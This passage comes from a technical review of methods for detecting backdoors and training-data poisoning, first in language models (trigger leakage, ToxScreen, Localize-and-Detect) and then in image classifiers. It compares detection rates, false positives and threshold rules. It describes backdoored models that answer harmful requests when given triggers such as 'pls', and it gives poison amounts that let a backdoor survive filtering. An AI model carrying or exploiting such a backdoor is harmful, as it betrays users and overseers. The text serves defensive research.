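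Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Steps 1 and 2 need no such knowledge, but the weights in step 3 differed between the two kinds of backdoor, and step 4 needs a measure that suits the behaviour. For example, checking for similar answers would miss a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because each request gets a different answer. They suggest designing further measures for other behaviours, and say their tests did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

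### When the trigger does not leak

The training sets in these tests were heavily poisoned. For the fixed output, half of about 2,600 examples contained the trigger, so the same string appeared about 1,300 times in each pass through the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a trigger also leaks when it occurs in 250 of 100,000 examples, a share at which Souly and colleagues could still plant a backdoor.

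Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the published scanner on four models with ordinary triggers, and it detected two. The trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs from those two models, but never in outputs from the other two, although their backdoors worked every time. The two missed models came from a study that trained only on the answers, not the prompts. This could explain the result, since such training does not teach a model to write a trigger that occurs only in prompts. But the missed models' training also differed in other ways, so Sun and colleagues do not attribute the failure to this alone.

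A trigger that is a topic may not leak either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that only one of 512 free outputs from the model with the Harry Potter backdoor was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Two other approaches work without leaks. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known harmful action and look for a change to the model's internal values that produces it. They then compare this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what topic it represents. The method recovered semantic triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to state its own trigger.

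### ToxScreen and a wider range of triggers

A scanner tested on only one kind of trigger may fail on others. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The attacks have four objectives: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, giving very negative answers, and speaking badly of one named person. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the training data for most models, and 1% or 5% for the rest.

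For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples, so they could check whether a phrase that looks like a trigger has the same effect in a model without a backdoor.

The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no trusted version of the model. The method that worked best, a token look-up, inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. This takes about 3.6 million prompts per model.

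The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows how well a defender could recognise the trigger among other strings, not whether they could find it. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but would need another source, such as leaked text, for a phrase like "the year is 2027".

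The paper plots the results for each attack but does not summarise them by trigger type or poisoning rate. Its text describes individual cases:

| Trigger type | Example | Result described |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" before or after the prompt | Ranked first in two models trained to answer harmful requests, with success rates of 97% and 87% |
| Several tokens | "the year is 2027" | No separate case |
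| Concept | Various names for Joe Biden | "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, up to 97% of the time |
| Style | Prompts in Gen-Z slang | No separate case |
| Named person | Any prompt about Elon Musk | No inserted phrase to find; considered invisible to a search over tokens |

Three search methods that use gradients to optimise a prompt never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

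The look-up has the same problem with false alarms. In Llama-3.1-8B, where "pls" ranked first with 97%, the typical random token still got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so a top rank there doesn't identify the trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. The claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is true only if "effective" means that the trigger works better than the random tokens.

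Comparison with clean models helped in some cases. Triggers that made three of the models label harmful prompts as safe worked 83% to 100% of the time, and no candidate stood out as much in the matched clean models. The paper gives no overall false positive rate.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues found that triggers and jailbreaks affect the model's internals differently. For refusals, they measure how far a hidden state lies along a direction that represents refusing, and call this value B. They then calculate how strongly a small change in the input x affects the dependence of B on the weights θ:

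M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The largest singular value of M, σ₁, sums this up in one number. It is large when the model refuses a request in the normal way. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism lowers it, so the score of a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Most jailbreak strings had a ρ above 0.8, while planted triggers usually fell below it. The names of US politicians in the Biden test scored between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender could therefore use the look-up to collect strings that change the model's behaviour, then use ρ to pick out the likely triggers. The evidence for this is still thin, because the paper sets the cutoff at 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, plots the triggers as averages for each model size, and does not report how many candidates the cutoff removes.

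Backdoored models also scored differently from matched clean models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. The difference reached 10 percentage points for some attacks. Hughes and colleagues recommend treating such a difference as a warning sign, but the defender in their scenario has no clean model to compare with.

### Poisoning activated by a task

Some poisoning has no trigger phrase. In task-level poisoning, the attacker's content appears whenever the model performs a certain kind of task. One model that Sun and colleagues trained mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its short verses.

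Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 18 models whose backdoor is activated by a task, and it scored them no higher than clean models. All 18 leaked fragments of the attacker's content, but none of the leaked strings looked like a trigger, because the task itself is the trigger. When Sun and colleagues put leaked strings in front of prompts for other tasks, the attacker's content appeared clearly more often in the output of three models, with increases of 75 and 79 percentage points in the two strongest cases.

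In Localize-and-Detect, the method of Sun and colleagues, the auditor can send prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base model and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but has neither the weights nor the training data. The auditor also has up to 30 prompts for each of 141 candidate tasks, which must include the affected task.

The method has the following steps:

1. Let the base model continue each prompt by up to 64 tokens.
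2. Give this text to both models and compare their probabilities at every position.
3. Average the differences for each task, and keep the three tasks with the largest averages.
4. For each of the three, generate up to 90 responses from both models.
5. Look for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never occur in the base model's. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the responses, flag the model and report the task.

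Step 2 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' probabilities and m is their average, it is

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the models agree.

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities. In the Llama models, the top-ranked task was either the poisoned one or one of two tasks about writing questions. Those two also ranked near the top in clean models.

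### How often the audit finds the right task

Sun and colleagues poisoned 216 models, each with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones. The attacks targeted three tasks: short verses, long narratives and turns in a dialogue. An attack counted as successful if its content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the task.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
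| Successful attacks | 53 | 49 |
| Affected task ranked first | 12 | 71 |
| Affected task in the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Model flagged and task correctly named | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The method therefore identified the right task for just over half of the poisoned models. Most of the misses were weak attacks, and for Llama it identified the task in 45 of the 53 successful attacks. The task was easier to find when there was more poison. The right task ranked in the top three for 18 of 36 Llama models with 10 poisoned examples, and for 30 with 50 examples. In a larger set of 30 clean models, the method flagged one, which had learned to write "make sure" in dialogue summaries. This phrase looked like planted content.

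These results depend on which tasks the method checks. When Sun and colleagues removed the affected task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. When they retrained 12 of the models with clean examples from 100 tasks instead of 20, the number of correct reports fell from 8 to 1. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought it back to 8, but with the original 20 training tasks, the same change lowered it from 8 to 6 and led to a false alarm. An auditor who doesn't know how many tasks the training data covered can't tell how many to check.

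Reading the models' activations did not improve the search. Comparing the two models' final hidden states put the affected task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, and comparing their attention outputs did so for 29. Both methods found the task in all 108 when the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but few auditors would have those. A related test used the model's internal values to identify individual responses containing the attacker's content, but its AUROC was 0.519, hardly better than chance.

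### Searching a dataset for what was recovered

The three approaches give a defender different things to search for. The token look-up in ToxScreen returns a string from the defender's own list. If that string is a real trigger, searching the training data for it will find poisoned examples, but the look-up does not recover any training text from the model.

Localize-and-Detect returns words from newly written responses, but these words can still lead to the poisoned examples because the model learned them there. For one model, the attacker's verses mentioned various Central American countries, and the most frequent new word was "shiny". It occurred in 3 of the 10 poisoned training examples and in none of the 1,000 clean ones. Searching the training data for "shiny" would have found those three, and reading them would have shown what to look for next. The method recovers short content better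 than whole sentences. It listed the exact planted name or sentence for 25 of 72 Llama models.

Only Microsoft's scanner recovers poisoned training text, and only if the model has memorised it. A defender could search the dataset for exact matches to the recovered trigger, then use embeddings to compare the passages the model leaks with the dataset, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did to measure memorisation. This comparison matters most when the recovered trigger is only approximate. A vertical bar with half a question attached can activate a backdoor but is a poor search term, whereas a leaked passage may match a poisoned example almost in full. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this method as a way to clean a dataset, so its true and false positive rates are unknown.

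## Detection rates and false positives

Most of the detection rates above come from the methods' own developers, who each chose their own attacks, datasets and poisoning rates. Comparing the methods requires running them on the same poisoned data. Li and colleagues did this for PSBD and six other detectors, with seven attacks on three image datasets.

### Seven detectors on the same attacks

The table shows the average TPR and FPR over the seven attacks, in per cent.

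| Detector | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 99.4 / 13.6 | 95.5 / 19.2 | 92.9 / 12.1 |
| SPECTRE | 92.3 / 40.6 | 55.6 / 48.1 | 53.6 / 49.7 |
| SCALE-UP | 89.9 / 24.4 | 45.4 / 33.8 | 72.2 / 25.1 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 85.5 / 15.7 | 50.3 / 18.5 | 73.4 / 16.7 |
| SCAn | 83.2 / 1.3 | too slow | too slow |
| STRIP | 68.9 / 10.7 | 61.4 / 9.9 | 53.8 / 9.5 |
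| Spectral signatures | 43.9 / 45.6 | 45.1 / 48.6 | 46.6 / 50.2 |

Six of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training set. The other, Adaptive-Blend, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs and 2% of Tiny ImageNet. It blends a faint pattern into the images and leaves half of the triggered images correctly labelled, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

PSBD had the highest average TPR on every dataset, and SCAn had by far the lowest FPR on the one dataset where it finished in time. But PSBD's developers ran the comparison, using public code for the other methods, and did not list the thresholds, which strongly affect the results of spectral signatures and SPECTRE.

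Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, STRIP found 68.9% of the poison on average, but its rate was over 99% for four attacks, 77.4% for ISSBA, 5.0% for WaNet and 1.4% for Adaptive-Blend.

### Discarding half the data

On the traffic signs, spectral signatures flagged 47.6% of the poisoned images (TPR) and 50.2% of the clean ones (FPR) for each of the six attacks with 10% poison. Discarding half the images at random would give 50% for both on average, so the method did no better than chance.

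The threshold explains much of this. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting for spectral signatures that removes 1.5 times as many images from each class as there are poisoned images in the whole dataset, up to half the class. With 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, that would be 7,500 per class, which is more than half of any class, so the rule discards half the dataset. The figures from Li and colleagues fit this rule. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures flagged 38.9% of the 5,000 poisoned images and 51.2% of the 45,000 clean ones, or 24,985 in total.

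SPECTRE also flagged about 25,000 images in the same test. Only 5,000 images were poisoned, so at least 20,000 of the flagged images were clean, which means the FPR was at least 44.4%. SPECTRE's FPR was 45.0%, close to that minimum, so it ranked the poisoned images almost as well as possible. Its FPR was high because it had to remove so many images.

Spectral signatures did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 because poisoned images outnumbered clean ones in the target class. With about 4,500 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, the class average lies slightly closer to the poisoned images, so the clean images get higher outlier scores. When Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 5%, the method's average true positive rate rose from 43.9% to 86.1%.

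SPECTRE's traffic-sign results also look odd. It had a TPR of 52.4% and an FPR of 49.7% on each of the same six attacks. Each rate and the corresponding rate for spectral signatures add up to almost exactly 100%, as if one method had kept the images that the other discarded. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than six attacks with identical effects.

The clean-label attack raises a similar doubt. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 would use every image in the target class, a case that Qi and colleagues avoid as trivial. Poisoning 10% of Tiny ImageNet would take 10,000 images, but each class has only 500. Either the attack changed some labels or the poisoning rate was lower than stated.

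### From rates to numbers of images

Precision depends on both rates and on the poisoning rate ρ:

precision = TPR × ρ / (TPR × ρ + FPR × (1 − ρ))

The table applies the rates that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 to its 50,000 training images.

| Detector | Attack | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | BadNets, 10% | 5,000 of 5,000 | 4,680 | 52% |
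| STRIP | BadNets, 10% | 5,000 of 5,000 | 5,085 | 50% |
| SCAn | BadNets, 10% | 5,000 of 5,000 | 405 | 93% |
| PSBD | Adaptive-Blend, 1% | 491 of 500 | 9,108 | 5% |
| STRIP | Adaptive-Blend, 1% | 7 of 500 | 3,416 | 0.2% |
| SCAn | Adaptive-Blend, 1% | 0 of 500 | 1,139 | 0% |

PSBD found 98.2% of the poisoned images in the Adaptive-Blend attack, but 19 out of 20 images it flagged were clean. At five seconds per image, a person would need more than 13 hours to check all the flagged images. For half of them to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 18.4% to about 1%. SCAn's flags were much more reliable for BadNets, but every image it flagged for Adaptive-Blend was clean.

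Attackers have little reason to poison as much as 10% of the training data. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the images in CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, and the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time. Poisoning 5% raised the success rate only to 99.8%. If PSBD's average detection and false positive rates on CIFAR-10 also held when 0.5% of the images were poisoned, about 3.5% of the images it flagged would actually be poisoned.

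Even when a detector has a very low FPR, most of the images it flags can be clean. Gao and colleagues tested their own detector, Telltale, on the Narcissus attack, which poisoned 25 images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10. Telltale found 24 of them (96%), but with an FPR of 0.61% it also flagged about 305 clean images, so its precision was only 7%. A person could still check all 329 flagged images in half an hour, which makes this result far more useful than PSBD's 5% precision on 9,599 flagged images.

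### Setting the threshold

STRIP and PSBD set their thresholds at a percentile of clean scores, which roughly fixes the false positive rate (FPR) whether or not the data contains poison. Qi and colleagues set STRIP to an FPR of 10%, and it flagged 10.3% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. Li and colleagues report no such test for PSBD, but its threshold at the 25th percentile would flag up to 12,500 images in a clean dataset of 50,000. A stricter percentile needs more reference images, because with only 100, a threshold at 1% depends on a single image.

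Spectral signatures and SPECTRE instead need an assumed poisoning rate. In tests by Qi and colleagues, who gave the methods the true rate, spectral signatures had an FPR of 4.2% for BadNets at 0.3% poison, 28.6% for a clean-label attack at 2%, and 48.0% for WaNet at 5%. At higher poisoning rates, the method removes more images from every class, including classes with no poison. If the assumed rate is too low, it misses poisoned images. For example, if a defender expects 100 poisoned images but the target class contains 500, the method removes 150 images from that class and so finds at most 30% of the poison.

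Statistical outlier rules flag only classes or clusters that look unusual, so in principle they can flag nothing in a clean dataset. When using Activation Clustering, Qi and colleagues removed any cluster that held less than 35% of its class's samples. SCAn flags only classes with an unusually high score.

Their own method, confusion training, also looks for unusual classes. It continues to train the network on the suspect data together with trusted images with random wrong labels. These labels change at every step and are weighted 19 times as heavily as the suspect data, so the network loses its ability to recognise ordinary stop signs. But the trusted images contain no trigger, so the network still associates the yellow square with "speed limit". The method flags images in the suspicious classes if the network still predicts their given label.

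### False positives without any poison

Most datasets probably contain no backdoor, so a detector's behaviour on clean data matters at least as much as its behaviour under attack. Qi and colleagues measured how much clean data each method discards and the accuracy of a network trained on the rest.

| Detector | Threshold rule | CIFAR-10 flagged | Accuracy | Traffic signs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
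| None | | | 94.1% | | 97.0% |
| STRIP | Percentile of clean scores | 10.3% | 92.8% | 11.0% | 96.2% |
| Spectral signatures | Assumed poisoning rate | 15.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% | 94.8% |
| SPECTRE | Assumed rate, applied to half the classes | 7.5% | 92.0% | 3.1% | 95.9% |
| Activation Clustering | Small clusters | 3.5% | 91.6% | 7.1% | 95.3% |
| SCAn | Unusual classes | 2.4% | 92.8% | 2.1% | 96.5% |
| Confusion training | Unusual classes | 2.2% | 92.2% | 3.3% | 96.3% |

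The 15.0% for spectral signatures is the share of CIFAR-10 that the rule removes if the defender expects 1% poison, or 750 images from each of the ten classes. Under the same assumption, the rule would remove up to 588 images from each class of traffic signs. These classes have between about 250 and 2,250 images, so the most common sign would lose about a quarter of its images and the rarer signs would lose half.

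Gao and colleagues ran three methods on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. ASSET, an earlier detector that assumes the data contains poison, flagged 37.0% of the images. Confusion training flagged 6.6%, three times the rate in its developers' test, and Telltale flagged 1.2%.

Telltale records each example's loss after every pass through the training data, keeps the part of the curve after the network has settled, and converts it into frequencies. It then groups the examples with DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and treats isolated ones as outliers. DBSCAN can return a single group, so Telltale can leave a clean dataset unflagged. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with 2-means, which always forms two groups, Telltale still found 97.1% of the poison in a poisoned dataset but flagged 51.0% of a clean one. Another method that always forms two groups flagged 42.8%.

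The low FPR also depends on the earlier steps. The FPR for BadNets rose from 0.17% to 2.13% when the method used loss curves from the whole training run instead of the later part. In a similar test, it reached 40.1% without the conversion to frequencies. Gao and colleagues claim an FPR of at most 0.61% in all their evaluations, but they report 1.24% for the clean dataset and 0.75% for a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

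### Why detectors flag clean examples

Some classes contain natural subgroups that can be wrongly flagged as poisoned. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the clean handwritten 4s split 30/70, so the 35% rule would discard the smaller group. Activation Clustering also flagged 3.5% of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, or about 1,750 images. Because the rule only removes clusters of fewer than 1,750 images, on average at least one of the ten clean classes must have split unevenly enough to look poisoned.

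Rare or difficult examples can also look suspicious, as in the crude check by Turner and colleagues, where most of the flagged images were clean. This can also happen in confusion training, where the reference set determines which images the network forgets. When Qi and colleagues reduced this set from 2,000 images to 250, the share of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 that the method flagged rose from 2.2% to 12.5%. They attribute this to the smaller set representing the clean data less well. With only about 25 trusted images per class, many kinds of bird or truck will be missing, so the network can go on recognising them and the method can flag them.

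Reference data from another source can cause even more false alarms. Qi and colleagues also tested a ready-made classifier that checks an image's frequencies for traces of triggers, without using the poisoned network. It flagged 0.8% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images but 34.4% of unpoisoned traffic sign images.

Shortcuts that a network learns from clean data cause false positives because they work like triggers. Blond hair caused false positives for Cognitive Distillation, and deer antlers did for ABS.

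Even without a backdoor, predictions under dropout can drift towards one class, so PSBD may also flag genuine members of that class. SCALE-UP had a higher average false positive rate on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, which fits Guo and colleagues' suspicion that networks overfit clean traffic signs.

### Accuracy lost with the clean images

The number of clean images removed is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. In the table for unpoisoned data, STRIP discarded 10.3% of CIFAR-10 and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. Activation Clustering discarded only 3.5%, but accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The pattern was the same for the traffic signs, where accuracy fell by 0.8 points with STRIP and 1.7 with Activation Clustering. A likely reason is that Activation Clustering removes whole clusters. If it discards most of the pictures of one kind of bird, the new network has few left to learn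 from, whereas removing scattered images leaves some examples of every kind.

In the test with 250 trusted images, confusion training removed between 2.0% and 21.4% of the clean images, depending on the attack. The retrained networks still classified 91.7% to 92.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93.0% to 94.1% before the defence. When the training data was unpoisoned, discarding 12.5% of it gave an accuracy of 92.1%, almost the same as the 92.2% after discarding 2.2%.

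Accuracy generally falls more when a defence discards more clean images. For WaNet, spectral signatures discarded 48% of the clean images, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. SPECTRE discarded only 22.7%, but accuracy fell to the same level. SPECTRE took its images from half the classes, so the remaining data was unbalanced. It also removes outliers, which may be the most useful images for training.

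False positives may be less of a problem with larger datasets. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, confusion training found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and flagged about 0.1% of the clean images. Accuracy after retraining stayed within half a percentage point of its earlier level. Qi and colleagues cleaned the data with a small network before training a much larger one on it, so the larger network did not have to train on the poison. It reached an accuracy of about 80.7%, with an attack success rate of 0%.

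### Backdoors that survive the removal

A high true positive rate does not guarantee that removing the flagged images will eliminate the backdoor. Qi and colleagues used a blended trigger to poison 1% of a traffic-sign training set, about 392 images. Activation Clustering detected 95.6% of the poisoned images. After the flagged images were removed and the model was retrained, the attack still succeeded on 71.8% of images containing the trigger.

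The table compares this case with others from the same paper. The numbers of images are calculated from the average TPR over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Detector | Poisoned images | Left after removal | Attack success before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, blended | Activation Clustering | 392 | 17 | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Traffic signs, blended | SCAn | 392 | 18 | 98.2% | 37.0% |
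| Traffic signs, blended | SPECTRE | 392 | 5 | 98.2% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | Spectral signatures | 150 | 12 | 93.5% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | Spectral signatures | 1,000 | 53 | 100% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Spectral signatures | 2,500 | 320 | 93.9% | 3.6% |

Seventeen images with a blended trigger did far more harm than 320 with WaNet. The attacks need different amounts of poison. Qi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, ISSBA stops working below a poisoning rate of 1% (500 images) and WaNet below 2% (1,000 images). The detector left fewer poisoned images than these thresholds in both cases. The WaNet data also contained 5,000 triggered images with correct labels, and any that remained would train the new network to ignore the trigger.

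Activation Clustering and SCAn left almost the same number of poisoned traffic signs, but the attack success rate afterwards was 71.8% with Activation Clustering and 37.0% with SCAn. SCAn's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When the number of poisoned images left is close to the minimum an attack needs, a few more or fewer can apparently determine whether the backdoor returns.

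The TPR that a defender needs therefore depends on how much poison the attacker supplied. If k poisoned images are enough to plant the backdoor and the dataset contains N, the detector must leave fewer than k:

TPR > 1 − k/N

Tran and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 that worked on more than 90% of triggered images with as few as 250 poisoned examples. If an attacker used that kind of trigger on 5,000 images, a detector with a TPR of 95% would miss 250, just enough to plant the backdoor again. If the attacker poisoned 500, a TPR above 50% might be enough to prevent the backdoor. The attacks on program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* need only 1% poison, so if 10% of the training data were poisoned, a detector that found 90% of the poison would still leave enough for the attack to work.

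In a blended attack on the traffic sign dataset, PSBD found 91.0% of about 3,920 poisoned images, leaving about 350. Qi and colleagues needed only 392 poisoned images to reach an attack success rate of 98.2% on the same dataset. Li and colleagues did not retrain a model on the data PSBD had filtered, so it is unclear whether the remaining images would have been enough for the backdoor to survive.

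For a defender who removes flagged images automatically, these results favour a threshold that catches more poison but raises more false alarms. Discarding an eighth of a clean CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by two points, while missing 17 poisoned traffic signs left most of a backdoor in place. False alarms matter more if the flags are also used to judge who supplied the data. Gao and colleagues warn that they could lead companies that buy data from many contributors to treat honest ones as attackers. Such a company needs high precision before it accuses anyone, even if it deletes the same images without review.

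## Where detection fails

The comparisons so far used a few datasets and mostly small images. As part of their review of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues ran a wider test of 16 published defences. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (large photographs in 1,000 classes), with four network designs and poisoning rates from 0% to 20%. The five attacks were BadNets, a blended trigger, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which adds a specially computed pattern to the image. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time.

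### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Four of the defences look for poisoned examples or triggered inputs. Two of them, spectral signatures and SCALE-UP, appeared in earlier sections. Of the others, Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, and compatibility clustering sorts the examples into groups. The table shows accuracy on clean images, followed by the attack success rate, both as percentages averaged over attacks and network designs.

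| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 0.5% | CIFAR-100, 5% | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 0.5% | ImageNet-1K, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 53.6 / 41.4 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 0.1 | 14.0 / 83.5 | 15.5 / 97.7 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 62.2 / 48.6 | 61.2 / 78.0 | 20.2 | 17.1 / 78.9 | 19.0 / 87.1 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.6 / 8.3 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.0 / 0.1 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
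| Compatibility clustering | 69.2 | 69.2 / 55.9 | 66.7 / 80.0 | too slow | too slow | too slow |

Without poison or a defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. On MNIST, spectral signatures and compatibility clustering often kept accuracy high but left the backdoor working. On ImageNet-1K, spectral signatures and SCALE-UP left the backdoor working and also ruined the model's accuracy. Metasift was the only one of the 16 defences that worked on ImageNet-1K, but it made the CIFAR-100 networks almost useless. The ImageNet-1K tests included no working clean-label attack, because Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time there even without a defence.

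The results on clean data are bad enough to suggest faulty runs. After spectral signatures, networks trained on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K had an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 14.0% with 0.5% poison, and there is no obvious reason why filtering would reduce accuracy more when the training data is clean. After SCALE-UP, the attack success rate was 33.4% with no poison in the data. A network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise, so a few collapsed networks could produce such an average.

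Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each method's public code, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings to counter it. Results also vary by chance between runs. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, accuracy on clean images was stable for most methods, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

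In tests on ten poisoned models for each set-up, three model-level detectors, including BAN, recognised successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

### What developers usually test

Over 73% of the 183 papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K. The most common attacks were BadNets and the blended attack, both from 2017, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most tests used dirty-label attacks with visible triggers, and clean-label attacks were rare. About 5% of the papers reported running times, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

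Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that developers almost never test adaptive attacks, but by their own count 58% of the papers did (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This count doesn't measure how hard the simulated attackers tried.

### A planted feature or a natural one

Better testing would expose weak detectors but would not produce one that works on every attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such detector can exist, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

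Many detectors treat poisoned examples as outliers. In classical statistics, this works when one knows roughly what clean data looks like, for instance that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so the defender cannot say which features belong in a clean dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other images. A dataset with many cats in hats is odd, but it could exist without an attack. An attacker may not need to change the data at all, because adding a small tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Similarly, antlers made CIFAR-10 networks predict "deer".

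The argument is strongest for clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct. By contrast, a person can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong, whatever the distribution of traffic signs. But an automatic detector can't recognise a stop sign without outside information, such as a set of trusted images. A defender may also know who supplied each image. Detection is therefore still possible, but every detector needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack.

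Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature by how much the model's output changes when the training set contains one more example with it:

g(k) = average output on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples with it

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output is the margin by which the model prefers an example's given label. With no poisoned images in the training set, the model should not prefer "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square, so the margin g(0) is low. If the attack works, the margin is high after training on all the poisoned images, so the strength s(k) must be large for some k in between. A natural feature with greater strength would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted trigger instead.

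One detection method estimates how much each training image raises or lowers a network's output for every other image. On CIFAR-10, this required training 100,000 networks for each test, usually on random halves of the training set. Poisoned images support each other because each one helps the network learn the trigger for the rest. A search program looks for groups with strong mutual support, and images that appear often in these groups get a high suspicion score.

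The AUROC was between 0.744 and 0.955 in eight tests. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in test 2) and trained new networks on the rest. The table shows the percentage of images with the trigger that these networks classified correctly. A value near 86% means the backdoor is gone.

| Test | Attack | Poison | No defence | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
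|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 31.0 | 85.1 |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | not given | 13.6 | 83.1 |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | not given | 13.3 | 83.7 |
| 5 | Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| 6 | Clean-label | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
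| 7 | Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| 8 | Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 71.9 | 84.7 |

The detector removed the backdoor in all eight tests but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the tests but left more of the backdoor in the last two, most clearly in test 8 (71.3%). Removing 5,000 images when only 750 are poisoned, as in test 1, means at least 85% of the removed images are clean. Checking one dataset also requires training 100,000 networks, which few defenders can do.

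The assumption itself failed in test 2. Each network was trained on a random 50% of the data, which included about half of the 2,500 poisoned images. That was enough for it to learn the trigger, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by using 30% subsets instead. But they found the problem by looking at how the output changed with the number of poisoned images, which a defender cannot count.

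### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

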